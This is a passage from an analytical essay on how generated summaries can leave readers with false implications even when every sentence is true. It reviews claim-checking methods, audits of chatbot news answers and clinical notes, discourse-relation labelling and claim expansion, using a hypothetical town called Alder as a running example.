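Defenders of claim checking can fairly reply that nobody designed it to certify a whole text. Min and colleagues call their score factual precision, warn that it doesn't measure what the text leaves out, and tested it on biographies, which consist mostly of specific facts that a checker can look up separately. But this defence of the method doesn't justify a product that presents a high score, or a citation after every sentence, as a reason to trust the summary's overall message.

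Splitting a text into claims is better for finding false statements than giving a single verdict on the whole text, because it shows where the errors are and how many there are. It also helps within sentences. In biographies by an early version of ChatGPT, the FActScore researchers found that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. One biography by PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web, called the baseball player Eric Hacker the International League's Pitcher of the Year, but according to Wikipedia he was its Pitcher of the Week. A checker with the right passage can find this error quickly, while someone reading the whole biography could easily miss it.

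People also tend to agree on verdicts about small claims. When two freelancers checked the same FActScore claims, they gave the same label to between 88% and 96% of them, depending on the system that wrote the biographies. Software can now do much of this work. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) represents a complex claim as a core fact with separate qualifiers. For example, "France has a population of 64.5 million" is a core fact, and its qualifiers are the year and the exclusion of overseas departments. If the year is wrong, the text loses one point, but the population figure doesn't count as false. On 157 biographies, the system's scores correlated at about 0.9 with scores based on human checking. Both sets of scores count supported claims, so the correlation shows that software can stand in for human claim checkers, but it doesn't show that the score reflects what readers end up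 believing.

A summary can be checked against its sources as a whole, without splitting it into claims. Rashkin and colleagues had people read an entire news summary, then the article behind it, and decide whether the article supported all of the information in the summary. They told these readers to fail a summary that was "misleadingly worded" or "missing important context", even though their formal definition covers only single sentences. A person with these instructions and all three Alder sources could reasonably reject the Alder summary.

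Other raters might pass it, because the instructions also told them to make no assumptions beyond what the text conveys, and people can disagree about whether the text conveys a cause. Raters also gave a single yes or no to cover misleading wording, missing context and altered details, so a "no" wouldn't identify the false link.

Claim checking is still the natural first step in examining a link, because one event can't have caused another unless both happened. If source B had counted 20 cases in both January and March, a checker could have rejected the claim that cases doubled without needing to ask whether the water was the cause.

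## How often generated summaries imply something false

Nobody appears to have measured how often ordinary generated summaries leave readers believing something false when every sentence is true. A proper count would use summaries that current models write in everyday work, rather than stories shuffled for a test or names chosen because several people share them. Researchers would first verify every claim and exclude any summary that failed, so that they didn't count false statements as false implications. They would then ask people who had read only the summary what they had concluded.

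Asking whether readers trust a summary isn't enough to measure how often summaries imply something false. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), people judged research abstracts and guessed who had written them. Only 3 of 33 guesses about fully generated abstracts were correct, but this result doesn't show what readers came to believe about the research.

The closest evidence comes from studies with other aims. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, had language models discuss an issue and then asked whether the facts that remained would mislead someone. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, looked for summary sentences with more than one plausible reading. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists audit chatbots' answers about the news. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted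 Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* counted causal errors in hospital summaries separately from other errors.

| Study | Texts | What it counted | Result | Were links without a connective included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) | News summaries by 16 extractive systems | Summaries with any of five problems | 30.3% | Only if two people found the summary misleading |
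| Liu and colleagues (2025) | Answers by GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B | Stated relations lost when software split the text | 1.24 per answer | No |
| Koupaee and colleagues (2025) | Generated summaries of meetings | Sentences with merged facts or lost context | 5.8% | Not between sentences |
| Wan and colleagues (2026) | Facts left after discussions by GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen 3.5 Flash | Sets of facts that GPT-5 judged misleading | 58% to 65% | Yes |
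| EBU and BBC (2025) | News answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity | Answers with a significant problem | 45% | Not separated in the main findings |
| *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* | Hospital discharge summaries | Causal errors among the hallucinations | 1 of 19 | No |

Fact-checkers' records also can't show how often generated summaries imply something false. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, found that unsupported inference was a common way for public messages to mislead, but fact-checkers had already picked those messages for scrutiny.

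### True facts that survive a discussion

Wan and colleagues studied groups of language-model agents that exchange messages. These groups lose facts in the process, much as a summariser does when it condenses a document. The study separates false implications from false statements unusually well, because its judge assessed only facts taken from the source.

The researchers collected 710 moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, and 1,044 disputed questions from the news. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, split the background to each into atomic facts, on average 12 per dilemma and 16 per news question. It marked about eight facts in each as critical, meaning that leaving one out could change how someone judged the issue.

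Each agent received some of the facts and a starting answer of yes or no. The agents then discussed the question for three rounds, under instructions to preserve the facts they knew as far as possible. In some groups, every agent read all the other agents' messages. In others, the agents were arranged in a chain or a branching tree, and each read only its neighbours' messages. After every round, GPT-5 listed the facts that still appeared in the messages.

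In one dilemma, a woman has repeatedly reminded her boyfriend to renew his passport before a trip that cost them about $1,000 each. She asks whether it would be wrong to say nothing more and let him miss the trip. One agent's first message reported that the passport had expired in May 2018 and that the couple had argued about it. Its last message mentioned the reminders and the trip, but not the passport. The whole group kept 40% of the facts.

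The next table shows how much the share of critical facts mentioned by at least one agent fell over three rounds. Each range covers the three ways of arranging a group.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.5 to 64.7 points | 67.8 to 72.7 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.5 to 23.3 points | 35.1 to 38.0 points |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 21.7 to 22.8 points | 28.3 to 29.6 points |

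GPT-4.1 may have lost the most because it writes more concisely. When asked to describe 100 news articles briefly, it used 87 words on average, while Qwen used 133 and Gemini 146. But most of the loss came from the discussion itself. GPT-4.1 agents lost 19.2 points on the news questions when they revised their own messages three times without reading any others, compared with 67.8 when every agent read all the others. Revising alone is closer to ordinary summarising, but Wan and colleagues don't report how often the facts that remained afterwards would mislead.

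Groups that mixed models from three companies lost critical facts more slowly. After three rounds on the news questions, they still had 60% of those facts, compared with 36% for groups that mixed three GPT models. Telling agents to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but barely increased the number of facts kept.

The researchers gave GPT-5 the complete list of facts and the shorter list of facts that survived, and asked whether the shorter list was likely to give a reader a significantly incorrect understanding through omission, framing, emphasis or a wrong idea of what caused what. They did this first for the facts that at least one agent had kept, and then for the facts that all the agents had kept.

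| Judged misleading | Dilemmas, kept by any agent | News, kept by any agent | Dilemmas, kept by all | News, kept by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 31.0% | 33.9% | 96.6% | 90.3% |
| After round 2 | 52.8% | 49.3% | 96.5% | 89.5% |
| After round 3 | 64.5% | 58.4% | 97.2% | 89.8% |

The paper doesn't break these rates down by model, so we can't tell whether GPT-4.1, which lost the most facts, also left the most misleading ones.

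The figures for facts kept by all the agents provide little evidence about the effect of discussion. Each agent began with only about half the facts for a dilemma, or a third for a news question, so they had few facts in common from the start. The rates were already about 90% or higher after the first round and hardly changed.

Groups that lost more facts were more likely to end up with a misleading set, but the relation was weak. The correlation between the share of facts kept and a misleading verdict was −0.259 for the dilemmas and −0.305 for the news questions, so the share kept accounts for only about 7% and 9% of the variation in the verdicts (the squares of the correlations). Some of the remaining variation may come from inconsistency in the judge, but Wan and colleagues point out that it also matters which facts disappear. After the first round on the dilemmas, groups of all three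 models still had at least 79% of the critical facts on average, yet GPT-5 already classified 31% of the sets as misleading.

For example, a longer Alder summary could include everything in sources A and C and still imply that the water was to blame if it left out when the rise began and what the clinic thinks caused it.

There are several reasons not to apply the rate of 58% to 65% to ordinary summaries. The researchers chose issues on which people disagree, and picked news stories partly because missing context could change how readers judged them. The judge, GPT-5, also saw only a list of facts, whereas a summary can warn its reader that other causes are possible. No human readers took part in this step. People did check which facts were critical, and their choices matched GPT-5's about 77% of the time, but the researchers report no such check of its judgments about what would mislead.

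Another test used 100 dilemmas on which people agreed and a single model gave the accepted answer when it had all the facts. After a discussion, the agents' own majority answer was wrong in 19.2% of cases. Missing facts could explain these errors, but so could agents talking one another out of the right answer.

The researchers also tested how false statements spread, which is a separate problem. They gave one agent in each group an invented claim about the news, and 58.9% of the GPT-4.1 groups' final outputs contained it. A claim checker could catch the invented claim by reading the original article.

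### Ambiguous sentences and lost context

Koupaee and colleagues wanted to know why people disagree about whether a source supports a summary. They call a sentence ambiguous if it has more than one plausible reading and the source supports it on one reading but not on another. Professional linguists examined 770 sentences from generated summaries of meetings and found 131 that were ambiguous (17%). They sorted these into 16 types, three of which concern context:

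- **Conflation** (28 sentences, 3.6% of the 770) merges separate pieces of information. In an example from the instructions, a city council approves more money for libraries and postpones a decision on longer opening hours for parks. The summary says that the council approved longer hours for libraries.
- **Decontextualization** (14 sentences, 1.8%) removes context that a statement needs. An expert describes a hypothetical attack on the power grid to show why security matters, and the summary says she "warned that millions could be left without power for weeks".
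- **Other context problems** (3 sentences, 0.4%) include inferring a cause or changing the order of information. In the example, a report mentions a shortage of parking in one section and a new garage in another, and the summary says the city is building the garage because of the shortage.

Together these make up 45 sentences, or 5.8%. The paper's counts for all 16 types add up to 155 rather than 131, but the counts for context agree with its overall percentages.

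The 5.8% is not a rate of false implications. The library and garage examples state the false or unsupported relation outright, so a checker could find it by comparing one sentence with the source. The power grid example is closer to a false implication, because the expert said roughly what the summary reports, but readers will think she was describing a real threat. The paper doesn't separate stated from implied claims in its 45 sentences, and some of the sentences may be true as most people would read them.

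The count also excludes links between sentences, because the linguists judged each sentence separately. Koupaee and colleagues say more work is needed to find out whether ambiguity can extend across several sentences.

### Errors in medical notes

Clinicians sometimes count false causes separately from other errors in generated notes. An evaluation of AI-assisted discharge summaries for rehabilitation patients at a 290-bed hospital in Japan found 19 hallucinations: 12 errors of context, 6 fabrications, 1 error of causality and no errors of negation. Ten of the 19 were major, meaning they affected a patient's diagnosis or care, but the causal error was minor.

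The count of one causal error in 19 presumably covers only causes that a summary states, so it would miss false causes that a summary only implies. Suppose a summary reads "The patient started a new drug on Monday. He fell on Tuesday." Both dates are right, but the patient's record shows that he tripped over a cable. The summary contains no hallucination, yet a doctor who reads it may stop the drug.

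The severity ratings follow a larger study by Asgari and colleagues. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, that study examined 12,999 clinician-annotated sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. It rated 44% of the hallucinations as serious enough to affect diagnosis or care. Some of the omitted facts might have prevented a false inference, as mentioning the cable would have, but the omission rate doesn't show what readers inferred without those facts.

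*Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* reports many more errors. The researchers found 134 errors in 20 notes that psychiatrists had written and a language model had rewritten, an average of 6.7 per note. The largest category was speculation, with 55 errors in 19 of the notes. Some of this speculation may have been about causes, but the published categories don't separate it. The researchers warn that figures from these 20 notes don't estimate how language models affect psychiatric notes in general.

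### Audits of news answers

In the EBU and BBC audit, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The EBU (2025) reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, affected 31%, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. Including minor problems, 81% of the answers had at least one problem, according to Pew Research Center's *New research shows AI assistants often misrepresent news content*.

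Sourcing problems, which affected 31% of answers, could account for the whole difference between the 45% of answers that were faulty and the 20% that had major inaccuracies. An answer with a wrong citation is faulty even if it leaves its reader with an accurate idea of the news, so we can't conclude from these figures that a quarter of the answers misled readers without saying anything seriously false.

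The journalists also judged whether answers gave enough context and kept opinion apart from fact. They were most likely to catch a false implication when judging context. For example, a journalist who knew about the caterpillars could fail the Alder summary for leaving them out. But an answer can lack context without implying anything false, so even a rate for missing context would not measure how often answers imply something false.

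The answers seem to have improved during 2025. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, compares the later study with one the BBC published in February 2025 and reports that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The 37% is lower than the overall 45%, probably because it covers only answers comparable with the BBC's earlier ones. There seems to have been no new round in 2026, since the October 2025 results still appeared in July in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

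### Why the counts differ

Rates per sentence look much lower than rates per document. If 1.47% of sentences contained a hallucination and errors were independent, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one. Part of the gap between the medical studies may therefore come from whether they reported rates per sentence or per document.

Judging one sentence at a time also excludes most implied links. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) has evaluators compare each summary sentence with the source document. Its category for wrong relations covers errors such as a wrong verb, preposition or adjective that distorts how things are related.

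Annotators who judge a whole summary can consider how its sentences relate, but they may overlook a problem in one part because the rest is good. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) reports signs of this in people's verdicts on false statements. Under the usual strict rule, a summary fails if it contains even one sentence that the source doesn't support. To test whether people apply this rule, the researchers had five language models separately judge each sentence in four collections of summaries that people had already judged as wholes.

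Each summary received two scores, its lowest sentence score and the average of its sentence scores. If one sentence in three is unsupported, the lowest score is 0, which fails the summary, but the average is 0.67. The average matched people's verdicts better than the lowest score did for all five models on two of the collections, and for three of the five on the other two. With the largest model and the largest collection (20,000 summaries), the correlation with people's verdicts was 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the lowest score.

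Mistakes by the models could produce the same pattern, because a single wrong judgment can reduce the lowest score to 0. The researchers checked 492 sentences by hand and concluded that the models were accurate enough for the comparison. They also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had passed. Of these, 61 were unsupported.

Zhang and colleagues studied stated errors, and nobody has tested whether people also average over false implications when they judge a summary. If they do, an annotator who noticed the suggestion about Alder's water might still pass the summary because its three sentences are accurate and well cited. Counts of false implications based on judgments of whole summaries would then be too low.

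Annotators also disagree about what a text implies. When two linguists in Koupaee and colleagues' study independently decided whether a sentence was ambiguous, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only about 0.40. It rose to 0.73 after two experts had reviewed the answers and settled each case. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, the rate of misleading summaries roughly halved when a summary was counted only if both annotators found it misleading. Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences among readers rather than carelessness. If only half of Alder's residents would blame the water, two annotators could disagree without either making a mistake.

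Annotators also know more than ordinary readers because they have the source. An annotator who has just read about the caterpillars may find it hard to imagine anyone blaming the water, and so miss a false implication. Annotators may also look so hard for omissions that they flag implications most readers would never notice. Only tests on readers who haven't seen the source can show which effect is stronger.

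### The missing study

A study to fill this gap could start with documents that people have asked a model to summarise, including sets of several documents, and with summaries of them by current models. Checkers would verify every stated claim and remove any summary that contains an unsupported claim. They should report how many summaries they removed, since false statements matter too.

People would then read the remaining summaries without the sources. They would first answer an open question, such as "What happened in Alder, and why?", because seeing a list of possible conclusions first could influence their answers. They would then say whether they believed particular statements, for example that the water caused the rashes or that the rise began after the switch. They would also need the option to say that the summary doesn't settle the matter, which Gershman and Ullman's experiments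 on "is associated with" did not offer.

A second group would answer the same questions knowing only that Alder switched suppliers in March and that rashes increased at some point that year.

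## Turning implied links into statements that can be checked

A checker can compare "The new water caused the rashes" with Alder's sources as it would any other claim. But the summary doesn't contain that sentence, so a person or program first has to write it. The task is to list, in plain sentences, the conclusions that a summary's readers are likely to draw.

The list should depend only on the summary. In the hypothetical second Alder, where the new water did cause the rashes, people read the same three sentences and draw the same conclusions, so the list should be the same. Each item should also make sense by itself, because a checker may see it without the summary.

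Researchers have built or proposed at least five methods that do part of this job, mostly for other kinds of text, such as political claims and newspaper articles. The table shows what each should produce for Alder if it works as intended.

| Method | What the program reads | What it writes | Result for Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring lost relations | A text and the claims split from it | A new claim for each relation that the splitting lost | Nothing, because no word in the summary signals time or cause |
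| Labelling relations | Two neighbouring sentences | The name of a relation | "Result", for the first two sentences |
| Implied sub-questions | A claim, sometimes with evidence | Yes-or-no questions | "Did the new water cause the rashes?" |
| Claim expansion | A claim or a longer text | Conclusions that readers are likely to draw | "The new water caused the rashes." |
| Comparing readings | A text, and then the evidence | The likely reading and the warranted reading | "New water is causing rashes" and "Rashes began to rise before the switch" |

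### Restoring relations lost in splitting

VeriFact, the checking system that Liu and colleagues built, includes a step that repairs the claims after a text has been split. For missing relations, it works like this:

1. A program finds the words in the text that no claim repeats.
2. Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen 2.5-32B) each judge whether those words signal a relation of time, cause or condition.
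3. The models check that no existing claim already covers the relation.
4. A model writes a new claim that states it.

In the answer about the price of gold, the leftover word "making" leads to a new claim that states the cause.

The system treats a relation as missing if any of the three models flags it. Each model alone found only 63% to 75% of the faults that people had marked, and the models agreed poorly with people (average kappa 0.33). Together they found 85% of the missing relations. That figure is based on little data, since the paper's averages imply that people had marked only about 23 missing relations.

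Accepting every flag also means accepting false alarms. Liu and colleagues weren't worried about these, because a model can rewrite a correct claim without making it wrong. False alarms would matter more in a list of implied links, where each unnecessary sentence attributes a belief to readers who may not hold it.

The repair reduced the average number of missing relations per answer by 37%, from 1.22 to 0.76. GPT-4o counted the missing relations and was also one of the three models that flagged relations, which could have made the method look better than it is. But a version that used only the other two models did equally well.

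The repair still depends on leftover words, so it would add nothing for Alder. An obvious change would be to show the models every pair of neighbouring sentences instead. The repair step would then become implicit discourse relation recognition, a task that computational linguists have worked on for years.

### Labelling the relation between neighbouring sentences

In this task, a program reads two neighbouring sentences with no connective between them and names the relation a reader would infer. Many recent systems start by supplying a connective, as the annotators of the Penn Discourse Treebank did. *Improving Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Natural Language Explanations from LLMs* (Wang and Wu, 2026) describes how the program places the two sentences in a template with a blank for the conjunction, a language model fills the blank with a word such as "but", and fixed rules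 translate that word into a relation such as comparison.

Wang and Wu's own system was right 73% of the time when choosing among four broad relations: time, cause or condition, comparison, and expansion, in which one sentence adds to the other. ChatGPT, given examples in its prompt but no special training for the task, was right 50% of the time. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) reports 64% as the best accuracy so far on the treebank's newer version.

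Much of the difficulty in identifying an implied link comes from the missing connective. *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (2025) reports that one program, choosing from about 15 relations each time, was correct in 90% of cases with a connective and 68% of cases without one.

Newer general-purpose models don't necessarily do better than small systems trained for the task. *BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025) tested several on 17 types of relation. On data in the style of the Penn Discourse Treebank, GPT-5-mini scored 47%, while the best trained system, with under 4 billion parameters, scored 79%. These data include relations marked by a connective, so scores for unstated relations alone would probably be lower. However, a trained system can learn the annotators' habits, while GPT-5-mini may lose points for a sensible answer they didn't choose. Li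 and Carenini didn't test the strongest models of 2025 or late 2026.

People often disagree on these labels too. Yung and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that two experts differ on about 44% of unstated relations. If so, a program that matches one expert's label 64% of the time agrees with that expert more often than a second expert would. The program has probably learned how a particular group of annotators labels relations, which isn't the same as knowing what readers infer.

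Yung and colleagues studied sentence pairs from novels, Wikipedia and the European Parliament. About ten crowd workers had labelled each pair by choosing a connective that fitted between the sentences. Between them, the workers chose an average of 6.3 different relations per pair, out of 29 available.

To see why, the researchers examined 100 pairs that the same three workers had labelled. In one pair, the narrator of a novel is so anguished that he fails his final exams, and by the summer of 1993 he has left for Paris to attend a second-rate business school. Two workers labelled the relation as a sequence in time, and the third labelled it as cause. Both answers are reasonable, and many readers would presumably infer both.

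Of the 300 labels, 35% matched at least one other worker's. The researchers attributed another 31% to ambiguity in the text and 15% to complex sentences or subtle cues that some workers missed. They considered 11% mistakes and attributed the remaining 8% to the task itself, for example when the connective for the right relation sounded awkward there.

*Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) also found that a pair of sentences often has more than one relation. Pairs had more than two labels on average, even after excluding labels that only one worker had chosen. Two different methods of collecting labels produced at least one label in common for about 88% of the pairs.

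This variation is useful for listing implied links. If only four readers in ten infer that the water caused the rashes, the link still belongs on the list. Yung and colleagues trained one model to predict how the workers' choices would be divided among 17 relations. Its predictions were closer to the actual division than those of a model trained only on the most popular label. It also predicted the most popular label slightly more often, though still only 47% of the time.

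A checker can't compare even a correct label with a source. Someone must first turn "Result" into the claim "The change of water supplier caused the increase in rashes". The method also covers only neighbouring sentences. It would probably give the sentence about Birch and Cedar a label such as "conjunction", meaning that the sentence adds a similar fact. That label is accurate, but it doesn't show that readers will infer a regional trend.

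### Asking what a claim leaves unstated

Professional fact-checkers often have to check things that a politician only implied. Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, tried to get a program to do the same. They gave annotators 1,200 complex political claims, each with the paragraph where the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact explained its verdict. The annotators wrote 6,555 yes-or-no questions that the explanations answered.

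One claim was a Facebook post stating that the American politician Nancy Pelosi bought $1.25 million in Tesla stock the day before President Biden signed an order for all federal vehicles to be electric. One of the questions was whether the purchases were improper insider trading. The post doesn't mention insider trading but suggests it by placing the two events together, much as the Alder summary casts suspicion on the water. PolitiFact found that the post misrepresented both the purchases and Biden's policy, and that the suggestion was false.

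The researchers sorted a sample of the questions into literal ones, which someone could ask after reading only the claim, and implied ones, which required further knowledge. There was about one implied question per claim (1.02), compared with 2.15 literal ones. They then examined 50 examples to see what knowledge the implied questions required:

- knowledge of a subject, such as law or the stock market (38.8%)
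- the wider context or background of the claim (37.6%)
- what the speaker was implying, as in the Tesla example (16.5%)
- care with statistics, such as noticing that the highest number of gun deaths isn't necessarily the highest rate (7.1%)

We can't tell from these categories how often implied links occur. The researchers classified as subject knowledge the question of whether Barack Obama's election caused a stock market crash, although it also concerns a cause that the claim only suggests. Other questions would help a fact-checker but don't match anything an ordinary reader infers.

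A language model with 3 billion parameters, trained on these examples, produced 74% of the literal questions in a test but only 18% of the implied ones. Adding PolitiFact's explanation to the input raised the figures to 95% and 50%. Some of that gain may have come from copying. In its paragraph about the Tesla post, for example, PolitiFact states outright that the post implied Pelosi was trying to profit from inside information. Alder's sources contain no such sentence about what the summary implies, so giving them to a program might help less.

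Current models are far more capable than this one, but the problem of what input to give them remains. A program given text about the caterpillars may generate good questions about caterpillars that no reader of the summary has in mind.

### Claim expansion

Chan and colleagues propose giving a language model a claim and asking it to write further claims that readers are likely to infer from it, especially ones that seem natural but don't follow logically. A checker then tests these inferred claims as well as the original, which loses points for each inferred claim that fails. The number of inferred claims to write depends on the importance of the original and the computing budget.

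In the tariff example with "or", the model should write that tariffs for other European countries may rise too. In another of their examples, the statement that tariffs for France will go up 10% appears twice, joined by "and". Logically, the repetition adds nothing, but people will think there will be two increases. A summary of two articles about the same event could mislead in the same way if it reported the event twice.

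Unlike labelling relations, the method directly produces a list of claims and isn't limited to a fixed set of relations, so it can include general patterns and mistaken identities. But the proposal describes expanding one claim at a time. If the method were applied separately to each sentence about Alder, it would probably miss the link between the water and the rashes, so the model would need to read the whole summary.

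Chan and colleagues expect some lists to contain irrelevant or invented conclusions. They suggest asking the model to rate its confidence in each one, then dropping those below a threshold or giving them less weight. They also warn that a model may add conclusions that reflect prejudice against minorities. Suppose a summary mentions a new hostel for migrants and then a rise in thefts. If the model lists the conclusion that the migrants are to blame, this may reflect its own bias, but some readers will draw the same conclusion, so leaving it out would miss a false belief that the summary encourages.

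Their position paper doesn't test the method and cites only indirect evidence for it. Language models can learn, for instance, that "the coffee is warm" suggests it isn't hot. They also make some of the same reasoning mistakes as people, such as accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is plausible. Chan and colleagues think these mistakes, which most researchers treat as faults to remove, could help a model predict what readers will infer. They therefore advise against training models for this job to follow strict logic.

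### Comparing the likely reading with the warranted reading

The closest thing to a test of claim expansion comes from Yi's RCMN, a collection of 2,216 public messages that fact-checkers had investigated. Yi defines how misleading a message is as the gap between what it encourages people to conclude (its likely reading) and what the evidence allows them to conclude (its warranted reading).

For example, one post gives accurate figures for changes in American poverty under Presidents Trump and Biden. Readers will probably infer that Trump's policies reduced poverty and Biden's increased it. The post gives too little weight to the pandemic, temporary relief programmes and the choice of poverty measure, so the evidence doesn't warrant that conclusion.

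Each message also has a label for the main way in which it misleads. Yi assigned one to 2,052 of the messages:

| How the message misleads | Share of labelled messages |
|---|---|
| Unsupported inference | 24.8% |
| Exaggeration or distorted numbers | 22.8% |
| Omission or selective presentation | 17.6% |
| Fabrication or alteration | 16.1% |
| Real content placed in the wrong context | 11.2% |
| Attribution to the wrong person or organisation | 7.5% |

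The Alder summary would fit at least two of these categories. It encourages an unsupported inference about the water, partly by leaving out the caterpillars. Under a scheme with one main label per message, an annotator has to choose between these categories.

Yi then tested whether five models could work out the likely reading and the label without the fact-check. The models received the claim, some details about who made it and when, and a short description of the context. Across the five models, the likely reading fully matched the reference version in meaning for 84% to 97% of the messages. The models did much worse at choosing the label for how the message misled. Yi scored this with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, gives every label equal weight, and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 0.52, and the other four ranged from 0.17 to 0.38.

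This difference makes sense because the tasks depend on different information. A likely reading depends mostly on the message, which the models had. Judging whether a message misleads by omission requires knowing what it omits, and the models didn't have that evidence. A program that checks a cited summary has the sources, so the low scores are less discouraging than they look.

The high scores call for more caution. A language model drafted the reference readings and people then checked them, so the test partly measures whether models agree with another model. Nobody asked ordinary readers what they had concluded. The context given to the models could also contain strong hints. One claim was only that credit card debt had passed $1 trillion for the first time, but the context included the fact that a state governor had posted it while criticising Biden's economic policies.

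Almost all the messages were misleading; only 63 were labelled "not misleading". The models were poor at recognising these, and the best scored 0.39 on that label. A program biased towards labelling texts as misleading would raise many false alarms on ordinary summaries.

A single likely reading of a summary may also contain too many claims to check at once. "New water is causing rashes that are spreading through the region" combines a claim about what causes the rashes with a claim that they are spreading, and it assumes that the new water came before the rashes. A checker could judge these claims more easily as separate sentences.

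### Do models infer what people infer?

All these methods work only if a model's inferences resemble those of human readers. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues compared the two directly using ImplicatureX, a set of 271 items checked by linguists. Each item has a short text, a conclusion the text implies, and a sentence that cancels that conclusion. The 31 items most relevant here, including the one about Fuji apples, come from *Wall Street Journal* articles and involve unstated causal relations. Others come from invented dialogues and recorded conversations.

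The researchers recruited 90 people to rate how likely each conclusion was on a seven-point scale, with five people rating each version of an item. They counted an implicature as recognised if its average rating, adjusted for how each person used the scale, was above the midpoint. They asked the models whether each conclusion was true or false, and counted the implicature as recognised if the model gave "true" the higher probability. To test cancellation, they checked whether the rating or the probability of "true" fell when the cancelling sentence was present.

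They also ran a control in which the models saw the conclusion without the text. The table gives the results for people and four of the models on the newspaper items. "Thinking" means the model reasoned before answering.

| | Recognised with the text | Accepted without the text | Confidence fell after cancellation | Recognised, then fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.90 | Not tested | 0.90 | 0.90 |
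| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Llama 3.3 and an older Llama of the same size tied for the highest recognition score of any model, 29 of 31, one more than people scored. Llama 3.3 accepted 22 of the 31 conclusions without seeing the text, perhaps because they were plausible anyway or because it tends to answer "true". The text implied every conclusion in the recognition test, so a model that always answered "true" would have scored 100%. GPT-5.4 accepted 12 conclusions without the text and 28 with it, which is better evidence that it inferred conclusions from the text.

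A model can fairly use its knowledge of what is plausible to find implied links, because readers also use what they know about water and skin. But the list should include only conclusions that the summary leads readers to believe, not ones they already believed. Asking a model about each conclusion with and without the summary would help to separate the two.

A summary may suggest a conclusion and then withdraw it. If a model doesn't detect the withdrawal, its list will include a conclusion that readers no longer draw. In the cancellation tests, Qwen 3 32B did about as well as people on the newspaper items, while Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning did clearly worse. When the researchers replaced the cancelling sentence with an explicit denial of the conclusion, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.65 to 0.81 and Llama's from 0.68 to 0.87.

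GPT-5.4's low scores may be partly due to how they were measured. The researchers could read exact probabilities from the open models, but had to estimate the GPT models' probabilities from ten answers. If GPT-5.4 answered "true" ten times out of ten both before and after the cancelling sentence, a small loss of confidence wouldn't show.

On the 50 items from real conversations, people recognised 78% of the implicatures. Llama 3.3 did best among the largest models, with 60%, while one small model, Qwen 3 4B, matched people's 78%. In one item, a speaker mentions living close to a golf course, which suggests that the family plays there, but later cancels this implicature by adding that the house is taking up their time. After cancellation, people's ratings fell for 92% of the items, while GPT-5.4's confidence fell for only 38% and Qwen 3 4B's for 66%.

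Generated summaries read more like newspaper articles than telephone calls, so the newspaper results are the better guide. But 31 items are too few to rank the models, and the models only had to judge whether a given conclusion was true. Claim expansion requires a model to come up with the conclusion itself. A model might agree, when asked, that the Alder summary implies the water was to blame, yet leave that out of a list it wrote itself. Yi's models did write the likely readings themselves, but the reference readings didn't come from ordinary readers. No study here compared conclusions listed by models with those people actually drew.

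### The list for Alder

Given the whole summary, claim expansion should produce something like this:

| Conclusion | What suggests it |
|---|---|
| Rashes at Alder's clinic began to increase after the town switched its water supplier on 1 March. | The summary mentions the switch first. |
| The change of water supplier caused the increase in rashes at Alder's clinic, or contributed to it. | The two facts stand together, and the summary mentions no other cause. |
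| Skin rashes are increasing across the region around Alder. | Birch and Cedar are the only other towns mentioned, and both report an increase. |
| The increases in Birch and Cedar have the same cause as the one in Alder. | The word "too" groups the three towns together. |

The first three are the implied links from the original example. Fewer readers would probably infer the fourth, so the model should give it lower confidence. A reader who did might assume that Birch and Cedar had also changed supplier, but neither had.

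The list needs careful wording, because a checker will find the false belief in the first conclusion only if the sentence says when the increase in rashes began. Source B supports the vaguer sentence "There were more rashes after the switch than before it," so checking that sentence would not reveal the false belief.

The second conclusion has the opposite problem. Readers may blame the water itself or dirt from the changeover, so the sentence has to be broad enough to cover both. "Or contributed to it" also allows for readers who think the water is only part of the reason.

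Some sentences don't belong on the list. "The clinic used to see 20 cases a month" follows from the statement that cases have doubled to 40. "The new supplier is cheaper" is a guess about why towns change suppliers, and nothing in the summary suggests it. "Residents should stop drinking the tap water" is advice that depends on the second conclusion, so a checker should check that conclusion first.

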